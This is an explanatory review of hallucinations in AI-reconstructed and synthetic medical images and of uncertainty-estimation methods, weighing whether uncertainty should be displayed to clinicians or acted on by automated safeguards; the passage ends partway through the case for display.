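# Should Uncertainty in AI-Generated Medical Images Be Shown to Clinicians or Handled by Automated Safeguards?

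## AI-generated medical images, their errors, and the choice between warning and blocking

An AI-generated medical image is one that a learned model has produced from a scanner's raw measurements, by removing noise from an existing image, or by converting another type of scan. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals already use such images, most visibly in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where commercial products shorten examinations by having the scanner take fewer measurements and using a model to compensate for the missing ones.

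AI-generated medical images usually look good. Occasionally they show anatomy that the patient does not have or omit something that the patient does have, and the false part can look as sharp and natural as the rest. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how far an image may be from the truth, but the estimate only helps if someone or something acts on it. A hospital could show it to the radiologist beside the image, or software could use it automatically to reject the image, call for a repeat scan or pass the case to a person. It is still unclear which approach protects patients better, and the answer depends partly on how the errors arise.

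### How AI makes medical images

Reconstruction means computing an image from a scanner's raw measurements. An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. Each measurement captures one spatial frequency of the image, or roughly how much of the image consists of stripes of a certain width and direction. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform turns the full set of measurements, known as k-space, into an image. Collecting the full set takes minutes, during which the patient has to lie still, so a faster scan collects only part of it and a model fills in the rest using patterns learned from earlier scans.

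Commercial AI tools typically make MRI two to four times faster (Haller, 2025, *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*). Some work on k-space, the raw scan data, and are often built into the scanner, where the user may have no access to the data that went into the model. Others work on the finished image, and the radiologist can still open the unenhanced version. In both cases, no one has a slower, conventional scan to compare against, because the accelerated scan replaces it.

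Denoising turns a noisy image into a cleaner one. It is important in nuclear medicine, where doctors inject a radioactive tracer and a scanner (PET or SPECT, depending on the tracer) maps where it collects. With a smaller dose or a shorter scan, the scanner detects less radiation and the image is grainier. A model can turn that image into something close to a full-dose one. A related technique, super-resolution, adds fine detail to a coarse scan.

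Conversion turns one type of scan into another. The most common example here is synthetic CT, an image that resembles a computed tomography (CT) scan but is computed from another scan, usually MRI. CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, which radiotherapy planners need to know to aim and dose their beams. MRI does not measure X-ray absorption, so the model has to estimate it.

### Why many images fit the same data

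*Mind the Detail* (Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes MRI reconstruction as the search for an image *x* that satisfies *y = Ax*, where *y* is the measured data and *A* represents the scanning process, including a mask that discards every part of k-space the scanner skipped. When enough of k-space is missing, infinitely many images satisfy the equation. If some detail *d* leaves no trace in the measurements, so that *Ad* = 0, then *A(x + d) = Ax*, and a patient with the detail would produce the same data as a patient without it. Choosing between the possible images therefore requires information beyond the measurements. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes the process as a balance between the acquired data and a prior, an assumption about what images normally look like. In a learned model, the prior comes from the training scans.

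Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, looked for medically important details that can hide in this way. They took brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, and simulated an eightfold acceleration. From one patient's scan they cut out a feature such as a set of blood vessels or a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac in a small gland near the centre of the brain). They removed the part that the measurements would register and pasted the rest into another patient's scan. The composite looked realistic and produced almost the same measurements as the unaltered scan. A U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, produced nearly the same image from both sets of measurements, and neither image showed the cyst. If the composite had been a real patient, the cyst would have been missing from the image.

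Some features cannot be added to an image without changing the measurements. When the researchers tried the same thing with a brain mass, a large part of it registered in the measurements, and once that part was removed, the rest no longer looked like the original mass. A reconstruction consistent with the measurements therefore could not have added that mass. The test conditions were also harsher than ordinary practice, because the acceleration was higher than commercial tools use and the data were reduced to a single receiver coil for simplicity, whereas clinical scanners combine several.

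Morshuis and colleagues found the same ambiguity in heavily undersampled knee scans. In their examples, the first reconstruction was too smooth to show cartilage loss or a badly sprained ligament, while other images that fitted the same measurements did show the damage. They attribute this to the dominance of healthy tissue in the training data, which means a model tends towards the healthy version whenever it fits the measurements.

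Synthetic CT has the problem in a different form. Dense bone and air both look dark on a conventional MRI scan because neither gives much signal, but on CT bone is white and air is black. Where the two meet, in the sinuses or around the ear, a dark patch on the MRI could match several quite different CT images, so the model has to choose one based on the surrounding anatomy and what skulls usually look like. This works tolerably for a typical skull but less well for a patient whose bone is unusually thin or dense.

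### Hallucinations

Researchers call an error in an AI-generated image a hallucination when it looks real, but they disagree on how much the term covers. *DREAM*, a position statement on nuclear medicine imaging by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), recommends defining hallucinations narrowly as "AI-generated abnormalities or artifacts that appear visually realistic and highly plausible" but are false when compared with a reference scan. Under this definition, a smeared or obviously broken image is an error but not a hallucination, because nobody would believe it. Its examples of hallucinations include false lesions that a denoising model added to PET images.

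The definition leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the model replaces a real lesion with normal-looking tissue. Xia and colleagues class that as a general error, but one of their own examples blurs the distinction. A model that converted MRI into PET showed falsely high glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region of the brain. Alzheimer's disease lowers uptake there, so the invented activity could make a sick brain look healthy. Haller counts disappearing lesions as hallucinations. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also includes them in its definition. It was written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration but does not represent the agency's policy. The wider definition is more useful for deciding who should act on a doubtful image, because a vanished tumour is at least as dangerous as an invented one. Under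 that definition, a hallucination is any realistic-looking structure or change in a generated image that is not true of the patient.

Kc and colleagues describe a CT super-resolution model that enlarged a coarse abdominal scan by a factor of four and drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. Nothing looked wrong until they compared the image with the normal-resolution scan. But medical staff can often recognise older kinds of artefact, such as the streaks around a metal implant, without a reference image.

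Haller is more optimistic about what a radiologist can catch, because a false structure may have a shape that no organ has, or may appear on only one slice or one type of MRI image. Haller also thinks hallucinations are probably rare at the accelerations that vendors recommend, but concedes that the subject remains "poorly investigated". Of the 93 studies of commercial tools in that review, most of which dealt with general image quality, only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. The review also includes a case in which tiny brain metastases seem to vanish on a follow-up scan that used a commercial AI method, then reappear on the next conventional scan.

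Iagaru and colleagues cite a less reassuring evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI product, in which Hakim and colleagues found new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. "Artefact" is a broader category than "hallucination", so this figure doesn't measure how often false anatomy appears. But in two patients the new artefacts were spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. This is the kind of cross-check Haller has in mind, and it works only when other images exist and someone looks at them.

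### Removing and adding tumours

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave the best-known demonstration that training data can produce such errors. They trained models to convert one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1), using synthetic brain scans with known tumour locations.

Their main model was a CycleGAN. It contains a generator, which converts the image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell converted images from real examples of the target type. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Cycle consistency adds the requirement that converting the result back gives the original image. The design is popular because it needs no matched pairs of scans from the same patient. However, the generator has to match the target collection as a whole. If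 that collection contains no tumours, the discriminator can recognise an image with a tumour as converted, and the generator lowers its training error by erasing the tumour. Cycle consistency does not prevent this, because the generator can encode elsewhere in the image the information needed to restore the original.

Cohen and colleagues had 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours. They built training sets from 1,400 and kept 300 for testing. For the CycleGAN, they kept the input side of the training set half healthy and half tumour, and raised the share of tumour images on the target side from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. The model removed tumours from the test images when the target set was all healthy, and added tumours to healthy brains when it was all tumour. Between those extremes, the share of converted images with an apparent tumour rose with the share of tumour images in the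 target set.

They put two other designs through the same eleven steps, both with matched pairs of scans. One also used a discriminator and was more stable, although its pixel errors still shifted with the mix of training cases. The other had no discriminator and minimised the difference from the true T1 image at each pixel. It was the most stable of the three but failed badly in one situation, when it was trained on scans without tumours and then given a scan with one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train a model and those it processes in use.

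Cohen and colleagues rightly call their example a caricature, since no hospital would knowingly train on a target set of only healthy images. They also used a small classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than doctors, to judge whether an image showed a tumour. Still, the same error can occur with a less extreme imbalance, such as when a disease is merely rare in the training data, and nobody can balance a data set for conditions they have not thought of. Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret converted images directly without proper tools for verifying the conversion.

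### Two sources of uncertainty

One candidate for such a tool is an uncertainty estimate, a number or map that shows how far a model's output may be from the truth. An uncertainty map has a separate value for each pixel, or for each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan. A reliability score is a single number for the whole image, which ideally indicates how safe the image is to use for a stated task.

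In the 2022 book chapter *Uncertainty quantification in medical image synthesis*, Barbano, Arridge and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. It includes measurement noise and the fact that one MRI image is compatible with several CT images. More training scans will not reduce it, though a different or longer scan of the patient might. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model's knowledge, because the training data were too few or too narrow to settle how the model should behave on this patient. More training data of the right kind reduces it. The hidden pineal cyst is mostly an aleatoric problem, while the pixel-by-pixel model trained without any tumours had an epistemic one.

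For a single voxel the two parts add up. Let θ stand for one plausible setting of the model's internal parameters, *x* for the input scan and *y* for the predicted value. Then

Var(*y* | *x*) = Var_θ[ E(*y* | *x*, θ) ] + E_θ[ Var(*y* | *x*, θ) ]

The first term, the epistemic part, measures how much the predictions of plausible models differ. The second, the aleatoric part, is the average of the variances that the models predict. Suppose two equally plausible models predict brightness values of 100 and 140 for a voxel, each with a standard deviation of 10. The epistemic part is 400 and the aleatoric part is 100, so the total is 500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22. Most of the uncertainty in this invented example comes from the difference between the models' predictions, so a longer scan of the same patient might not help much.

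The type of uncertainty therefore affects what to do next. Barbano and colleagues argue that if it is aleatoric, one should treat errors as unavoidable and either not use the prediction or account for the error in later analysis. If it is epistemic, developers should collect more training data, which could improve the next version of the software but would not help the patient being scanned now. Both responses depend on reliable uncertainty estimates, and they warn that deep learning models are often overconfident.

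### A map, a score, or "behind closed doors"

Barbano and colleagues then describe three ways to bring the estimate into clinical practice. One is to show clinicians a map, for instance of the variance of each voxel. A map gives the most detail, but they expect it to disrupt clinical work more than a single number would. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* is more favorable to maps and suggests that they can guide interpretation when shown with the image.

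Another option is to give each image a single reliability score. Barbano and colleagues find this "very tempting" but note that there is no obvious way to reduce a million voxel values to one. An average would not work, because a false lesion may occupy only a few dozen voxels in an otherwise excellent image. They want the score to indicate whether the image is usable for the task at hand.

The remaining option is to use the uncertainty estimate without showing it to the clinician. The system can use the estimate to stop a bad image from going further, or pass it with the image to the next piece of software. A program that outlines tumours, for example, could then take the uncertainty map as an additional input.

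Barbano and colleagues illustrate a background defence with combined PET/MR scanners. PET detects radiation from a tracer inside the body, but tissue absorbs some of that radiation, and bone absorbs more than soft tissue. An accurate PET image needs a correction for this absorption. A PET/CT scanner derives the correction from its CT scan, but a PET/MR scanner has no CT, so software computes a synthetic one from the MRI. If a patient has unusually high or low bone density, the synthetic CT may be wrong, which makes the correction wrong too, and the PET image then shows too much or too little tracer. In principle a physician would check the synthetic CT first, but Barbano and colleagues report that this rarely happens, even though a gross fault such as air in the middle of the brain would be easy to spot. They propose that the system abstain from using the synthetic CT and request a clinician's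 help when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

The chapter proposes this approach but reports no trial of it. It makes a fair case that display alone has limits, because few physicians open the synthetic CT to which an uncertainty map would be attached. The proposal also combines automation with human judgment, since the machine blocks the image and a person decides what happens next. An automated safeguard is a mechanism that acts on an uncertainty estimate without waiting for a clinician to interpret it. When the safeguard hands an uncertain case to a person, that is a referral. An uncertainty display is anything that presents the estimate to the clinician, whether a map, a score or a warning.

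Setting the threshold is harder than the example suggests. Barbano and colleagues note that in radiotherapy planning, a defect in the synthetic CT hardly matters if it lies outside the path of the beams. An image with a hallucinated tumour can't be used to plan treatment of that tumour, but it might still serve a clinician investigating something else. A safeguard with one fixed limit for all purposes would block some usable scans and pass some dangerous ones. Clinicians know what the scan is for, which favours showing them the uncertainty, provided they use the information well.

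Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Clinicians can also show it by assuming that an image is sound because no alert appeared. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a display that made clinicians more suspicious of all images equally would not achieve it.

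## How uncertainty is computed and whether it finds real errors

Without a true image for comparison, software has to estimate the error in an AI-generated image indirectly. It can generate the image several times, with different models or different random choices, and measure how much the results vary. It can also use a separate model, trained on past cases where the true image was available, to predict where errors tend to occur. Researchers test both methods artificially by discarding part of the data from complete scans, so they know the actual error and can compare it with the estimated uncertainty.

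### Several models, or several samples from one

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. Training involves random choices, so the models end up with different internal parameters and produce slightly different images of the same patient. If there are *K* models and model *k* gives a pixel the brightness *x*_k, the software calculates

*m* = (*x*_1 + … + *x*_K) / *K*

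*s*² = [(*x*_1 − *m*)² + … + (*x*_K − *m*)²] / (*K* − 1)

The mean *m* can serve as the final image, and the variance *s*² goes into the uncertainty map. Suppose five models give one pixel the values 0.47, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.02. If they give another pixel 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, the mean is still 0.50 but the standard deviation is about 0.24. Both pixels look the same in the final image, but the map shows much higher uncertainty for the second.

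Disagreement between the models in an ensemble reflects epistemic uncertainty. In *Predictive uncertainty in deep learning–based MR image reconstruction using deep ensembles* (Küstner, Hammernik and colleagues, 2024), each model also predicts the noise in its own output, which adds the aleatoric part. The paper tests five network designs on fastMRI scans and reports a good correlation between uncertainty and error. The uncertainty also changed with the share of scans with disease. However, the pattern of uncertainty differed between designs, so an uncertainty map depends on the network as well as the patient.

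Drawing several samples from one large network takes less computation than training five or ten. Many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off some of their internal units during training. Developers normally turn dropout off afterwards. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Model-Based Synthetic Image Quality Metrics* (Bench and Thomas, 2025) explains Monte Carlo dropout, in which developers leave dropout on, run the same input through the network many times and use the variance of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

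Diffusion models, a type of generative model, offer another way to sample. Each run starts from random noise and can end in a different image that fits the same measurements. This variation is closer to aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from what the scanner did not measure. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) calculates its variance maps from 100 such reconstructions. As with ensembles, the choice of model affected the result, and one version had slightly higher variance than the others in uniform areas such as the thigh bone and shinbone.

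### Errors that all the models share

Variance cannot reveal a mistake that every model makes. For a pixel whose true value is *x*, the average squared error of the models has two parts:

average of (*x*_k − *x*)² = (*m* − *x*)² + average of (*x*_k − *m*)²

The last term is the spread between the models, which software can measure without a true image. The term before it is the squared bias, which does require a true image because bias is how far the models' average is from the truth. If all five models erase the same cyst, the spread there is close to zero but the bias is large. This is a realistic risk when the models all learned from the same scans.

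Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues tested for shared errors in *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (2025). They used scans of presumably healthy brains and trained an ensemble of five to ten models for each of five network designs. They then used software to warp the reconstructed brains to match the reference scans and recorded how much each spot had to expand or shrink. These distortions reached around 6% and extended over large structures in the worst-performing design, while in the best they were more localised and did not exceed about 3%. The map of pixelwise standard deviation did not show the systematic part of the distortion.

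They also used the program SynthSeg to outline brain structures and compare their volumes with the reference. The two designs with the highest image quality scores had less variance than the others but more bias. A variance map would therefore have looked most reassuring for the models whose volumes were most consistently wrong. A volume error of a few percent matters because trials of Alzheimer's treatments often judge success by how much the brain shrinks. The study does not show how often ensembles miss lesions, since its subjects were healthy.

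In *Evaluation of model uncertainty in AI-based synthetic CT generation from CBCT*, Quintero, Cerviño and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic CTs for 65 patients with abdominal tumours from cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan that the radiotherapy machine can take before a treatment session. They made uncertainty maps for two of their three models by training each model ten times, and for the third by drawing 100 samples from a single trained model. They then planned the radiation dose on both the synthetic and the real CT and compared the two using the gamma index, a standard measure of agreement between dose distributions.

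Over the whole abdominal image, uncertainty and the gamma index were strongly correlated (Spearman's coefficient 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match in rank). In the target volume, the tissue the treatment has to hit, the coefficient was only 0.01, so the uncertainty map was uninformative about the tumour.

The second figure is limited evidence because only a tenth of the patients were in the test set, and the doses were already nearly right, with gamma pass rates of 96% to 97%, which left little error for a map to predict. A synthetic CT with a serious fault in the target might give a different result. Quintero and colleagues favour displaying the uncertainty, but their figures show that a good correlation over the whole image may not hold in the part that matters most.

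### Learning from past errors

A model can also learn to estimate uncertainty from cases where the true image is known, rather than by measuring disagreement. It can then also detect shared errors if they occurred in its training cases. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with brain and knee scans from fastMRI. It adapts a method from *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) that gives every pixel a range of plausible values.

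The method trains an ordinary reconstruction network and then freezes it. Two smaller networks take the finished image and predict, for each pixel, how far the true value might lie below and above the reconstructed one. These distances are called the lower and upper offsets.

The smaller networks learn the offsets through quantile regression. A quantile is a value below which a given share of cases fall, so the 95% quantile of a pixel's true brightness is a level that it exceeds only 5% of the time. To estimate a quantile *q*, training penalises a guess *g* as follows when the true value is *y*:

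penalty = *q*(*y* − *g*) if *y* is above *g*

penalty = (1 − *q*)(*g* − *y*) otherwise

For *q* = 0.95, the penalty for a guess that is too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the upper limit until only about one true value in twenty lies above it. For the lower limit, *q* is 0.05 and the penalties are reversed. The two limits together form a 90% interval.

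In practice the learned intervals are often too narrow or too wide. Conformal prediction corrects them with held-out cases, which neither network saw in training and for which the true images are available. Giannakopoulos and colleagues used 689 brain volumes for this (a volume is one complete 3D scan). They searched for the smallest factor λ that, when it multiplies all the offsets, keeps the share of true pixel values outside the intervals below a chosen limit. The final interval for a pixel with reconstructed value *x* is

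[*x* − λ × lower offset, *x* + λ × upper offset]

For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.50, a lower offset of 0.02 and an upper offset of 0.03. λ was 1.54 for the brain at fourfold acceleration, so the interval runs from 0.50 − 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.469 to 0.50 + 1.54 × 0.03 = 0.546. The uncertainty map shows the interval's width, 0.077.

The calibration factor λ was above 1 at every acceleration, which means the networks had been overconfident. It rose from 1.31 at twofold acceleration to 1.87 at tenfold, so the overconfidence was greater for faster scans. Repeating the calibration at sixfold acceleration with half or a quarter of the cases changed λ by less than 3%.

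The coverage of these intervals, meaning the share of true values they contain, is less clear. The paper defines coverage as 1 − α and then sets α to 90%. Read literally, this definition requires the intervals to contain only 10% of the true values, and the networks would be estimating the 45% and 55% quantiles. Giannakopoulos and colleagues probably meant 90% coverage, or α = 0.1, the value Angelopoulos and colleagues use as their example. However, Giannakopoulos and colleagues assess their maps by comparing them with the error, not by counting how many true values fall inside the intervals, so their work is not good evidence of 90% coverage.

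### How closely the maps follow the error

With quantile regression, the correlation between uncertainty and true error in brain scans was 0.90 to 0.92 at fourfold acceleration and above (1 is a perfect linear relationship). It was 0.82 at twofold, which the researchers attributed to the errors being small and evenly spread. A simpler method, in which a network predicts the size of the error directly and uses it as the offset in both directions, reached only 0.69 for the brain at fourfold acceleration. For the knee at fourfold, quantile regression reached 0.80 and the simpler method 0.24.

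The last figure is more likely due to the smaller set of knee training data (973 volumes, against 4,469 for the brain) than to the small calibration set (50 knee volumes, against 689 for the brain), which is the explanation Giannakopoulos and colleagues give. Calibration multiplies every width in the map by the same λ, and this cannot change a correlation coefficient. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to another weakness of the simpler method, which is that a network's errors tend to be smaller on its own training images than on new ones.

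By the same reasoning, the high correlations are due to quantile regression, because calibration sets the scale of an uncertainty map but cannot make it highlight the right places.

The correlations also depend on the blurring that Giannakopoulos and colleagues applied to both maps to suppress pixel-level noise before comparing them. Without it, the correlation fell from roughly 0.90 to 0.39, although a version calculated region by region still reached 0.84. The uncertainty map is therefore good for locating the general area of an error but much worse for locating the exact pixel. That may be enough for a clinician looking at a lesion several millimetres wide, but less so for a tiny metastasis.

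An uncertainty map can also correlate well with error over a whole image and still miss a false lesion. In a slice of 320 by 320 pixels, a false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels makes up about 0.1% of the image. A map could be wrong about those 100 pixels and still have a high correlation if it correctly shows low uncertainty in the empty background and higher uncertainty in bright, detailed tissue.

Individual examples are encouraging. In several abnormal brains, uncertainty was higher over the lesion, where the reconstruction was less accurate, and it rose sharply around an artificial bright lesion that Giannakopoulos and colleagues had added as a test. Angelopoulos and colleagues show a knee scan in which a hallucinated detail lies in an area of high uncertainty. *QUTCC* (2025), which refines their method, has a similar MRI example in which both methods gave high uncertainty at the false feature.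 But these single examples don't show how many hallucinations such maps would miss in a large set of scans.

High uncertainty over a lesion may only mean that the training data contained few like it, not that the lesion is false. One real meniscal tear (damage to knee cartilage) had low uncertainty because the network reconstructed it well.

A lesion missing from the reconstruction is harder to catch than one falsely added. The networks that predict the offsets take only the finished reconstruction as input, and where a lesion has disappeared, it shows healthy-looking tissue. The networks can still widen the interval if reconstructions are often wrong in similar regions, but they have no direct evidence that this patient has a lesion there. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when the reconstruction is "confidently wrong".

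### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction is attractive because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model. In the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the user chooses α, the share of pixels that may fall outside their intervals, and δ, the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee is then

P(expected share of pixels outside ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

If both are 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives intervals containing at least 90% of the true pixel values, on average over new images.

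The method adds a safety margin to the share of misses measured during calibration, in case the calibration cases are unrepresentative by chance. In its simplest form the margin is √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) for *n* calibration cases. With 689 cases and δ = 0.1, this is about 4 percentage points, so if the limit is 10%, no more than about 6% of calibration pixels may be misses. With 50 cases the margin is about 15 points, so no λ could meet the 10% limit. Tighter formulas exist, but small calibration sets remain a problem for all of them.

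Even when the guarantee holds, it does not ensure that the intervals are right for a particular lesion. If 10% of pixels may fall outside their intervals, a slice of 102,400 pixels can have 10,240 such pixels, and a false lesion of 100 pixels could lie entirely among them. Coverage may also be well below 90% in one patient if it is higher in others. The intervals can even meet the requirement while systematically missing the most difficult pixels, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, and those pixels are often the ones a radiologist cares about.

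*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows a similar problem in models that classify images, where the conformal method gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of an interval. In a collection of photographs covering seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above target for ordinary moles, which were common, and below target for every other condition, including melanoma. Fixing this requires a separate calibration set for each condition or patient group, which is difficult to collect for rare diseases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not imply coverage in subgroups.

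The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases. When Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from two others, coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Coverage also fell short when they kept the same hospitals but changed the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage there.

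Coverage can drop drastically. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from patient data, not images. Coverage was between 22% and 25% in a different patient population, against a target of 90%. The paper suggests that hospitals could use such a drop as an alarm. This is sensible where the correct answer eventually becomes known, but to measure coverage in accelerated MRI, a hospital would have to give some patients the slower, unaccelerated scan.

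An uncertainty map can still be useful under distribution shift. When Giannakopoulos and colleagues changed which parts of k-space the scanner sampled, both the error and the predicted uncertainty rose. But the uncertainty may not always rise enough.

### A limit set by the measurements

Part of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect model, because two different brains can give nearly the same measurements. Iagaru and colleagues showed this with their hidden cyst example and also worked out what it implies for any reconstruction method.

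The feasible set for given measurements *y* contains all the realistic images that could have produced *y*, allowing for some noise. Its diameter *D* is the distance between the two images in it that differ most. If a method returns a single image, that image must be at least *D*/2 away from one of those two, and either could be the true image of the patient.

Suppose a region has a brightness of 0.2 in healthy tissue and 0.8 with a lesion, and the measurements fit both, so *D* is 0.6. A method that returns 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 either way, and its image probably looks blurred. A method that returns 0.2 produces a sharper, more realistic image. It is exactly right for a healthy patient, but for a patient with a lesion it is wrong by 0.6 and can make the lesion disappear from the image.

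Iagaru and colleagues prove that some small hallucinations are unavoidable. They consider a method that produces realistic images consistent with the measurements and gives nearly the same image each time it runs on *y*. If the feasible set is wide enough, the method will show a false detail for at least one patient who could have produced *y*. This applies to every type of model, and only different or additional measurements can lower the limit. However, such a method cannot hallucinate a detail larger than *D*.

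Low variance between samples on a variance map is reassuring if the measurements are consistent with only a narrow range of images. If the range is wide, low variance is one of the conditions under which the theorem predicts a hallucination. In that case, a good sampler would produce some images with the lesion and some without, so the variance would be high. Iagaru and colleagues warn that generative models may not sample this faithfully, and that a hallucination can then appear as a high-confidence feature.

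Conformal intervals can also miss rare findings. If one in a thousand patients with similar measurements has a cyst at a certain spot, an interval that is right for the other 999 easily meets a 90% coverage target. The map would show low uncertainty there even though the interval is wrong for the patient with the cyst.

In principle, software could estimate *D* and warn when it is large. Iagaru and colleagues propose estimating it by searching a collection of scans for different images with matching measurements. When they tried this on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, they found no pair that matched closely enough, because patients vary too much for such matches to turn up by chance. The automatic search therefore could not be used.

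Their alternative, the cut-and-paste test that produced the hidden cyst, is useful only when someone already suspects a specific error. If a radiologist wonders whether the reconstruction missed a cyst at a certain place, software can paste one in there. If the result looks realistic and still fits the measurements, the radiologist cannot rule the cyst out.

### From a map to a single score

A safeguard that accepts or rejects a whole scan needs a single uncertainty score, and so does a clinician who has no time to study an uncertainty map. There are many ways to combine 100,000 pixel values into one score, and they can rank the same scans in opposite orders.

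In one invented scan of 320 by 320 pixels, the uncertainty is 0.02 everywhere except in a false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, where it is 0.40. A second invented scan of the same size has no false lesion but is slightly noisier, with an uncertainty of 0.03 throughout.

| Score | Scan with false lesion | Noisier scan | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | 0.020 | 0.030 | Small errors disappear in the average |
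| Highest single pixel | 0.40 | 0.03 | One noisy pixel can decide the score |
| Highest mean of any 10 × 10 patch | 0.40 | 0.03 | Depends on choosing a suitable patch size |
| Mean of the most uncertain 1% | 0.057 | 0.030 | Changes if someone crops the background |
| Mean of pixels above 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | Can fall when uncertainty rises |

The mean ranks the wrong scan as more dangerous. The mean of the most uncertain 1% of pixels changes with cropping. If someone crops the first scan to a quarter of its area around the lesion, that 1% contains fewer background pixels and its mean rises from 0.057 to about 0.17, although the lesion hasn't changed. The average of the pixels above a threshold can make a scan seem safer when it has become less certain. If a second area of the same size goes from 0.05 to 0.15, it crosses the threshold and pulls the average down from 0.40 to 0.275.

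Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared such rules in *Better than Average*. Their maps came from segmentation models, which outline objects in an image, and covered images of lung nodules, cells, street scenes and crops. One task was to use the score to recognise images unlike the training data. The mean, the usual choice, came close to random guessing in six of ten tests. It did very well on large malignant lung nodules, where the uncertain area was big enough to affect the average.

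No rule was best everywhere. Averaging uncertainty within each outlined structure worked well for recognising unfamiliar images, as did a combined score based on whether several measures look normal together. The threshold rule was the worst at that task but was good at finding faulty outlines in some data sets. The combined score is a reasonable default, but it needs a large, representative collection of normal cases.

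These results may not carry over fully to generated images. If a model has erased a tumour, software that averages uncertainty within outlined structures has no tumour region to measure. A doctor can outline the region by hand when an earlier scan shows where to look, as in radiotherapy planning, but the synthetic CT study examined the target volume and found no useful relationship there.

A system can also estimate the quality of the whole image directly instead of condensing a map. In *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) combine several sampled reconstructions with conformal prediction to bound how poor an accelerated MRI image is likely to be. The bound applies to standard quality measures such as PSNR, which is based on the average squared error, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.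 Its advantage is that it covers the image as a whole, with a chosen error rate. But *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) points out that a good PSNR does not establish that the visible details are real, and Iagaru and colleagues make the same objection to SSIM for small hallucinations.

A more promising option is to measure uncertainty in the result the image is needed for. If the task is to measure a tumour, software can outline it in each sampled image and compare the volumes. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes scores of this kind, based on how much several outlines overlap or how much their volumes vary. A doctor can interpret a spread from 9 to 15 millilitres, and the spread could also be used to determine when a scanner should stop collecting data. However, the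 score doesn't cover anything outside the task, so a scan that is fine for measuring the liver could still contain an invented loop of bowel.

Task scores also reflect errors in the measurement tool. When Trautmann and colleagues switched SynthSeg to its faster mode on the same reconstructed images, the volumes became more biased, and the estimates for the cerebellum changed noticeably for two of the network designs.

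## The reasoning for display, for automatic action and for both

An imperfect uncertainty estimate can still prevent harm if it leads to the right action. A clinician can weigh the estimate against everything else known about the patient, while software can act on it immediately and consistently. Each approach has weaknesses, and some are worse for AI-generated images than for ordinary AI advice.

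### The case for showing the estimate

Clinicians know things that the reconstruction software usually doesn't, such as why the patient came, what earlier scans showed and whether another test could settle a doubt. If an uncertainty map highlights a spot in the liver but the scan was ordered to examine the spine, they can probably ignore it. If last year's scan showed a tumour at that spot, they can open the unenhanced image, check the other sequences or order a slower scan. An automated safeguard would treat both patients the same unless its developers had planned for the difference.

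*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such background information. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The history contained the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Seeing the history brought the radiologists' readings closer to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

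A mathematical argument also supports display. A clinician who updates their beliefs correctly can give useless information no weight, so extra information never makes their decisions worse on average. Hiding an uncertainty estimate from such a clinician could make their decisions worse on average, but not better.

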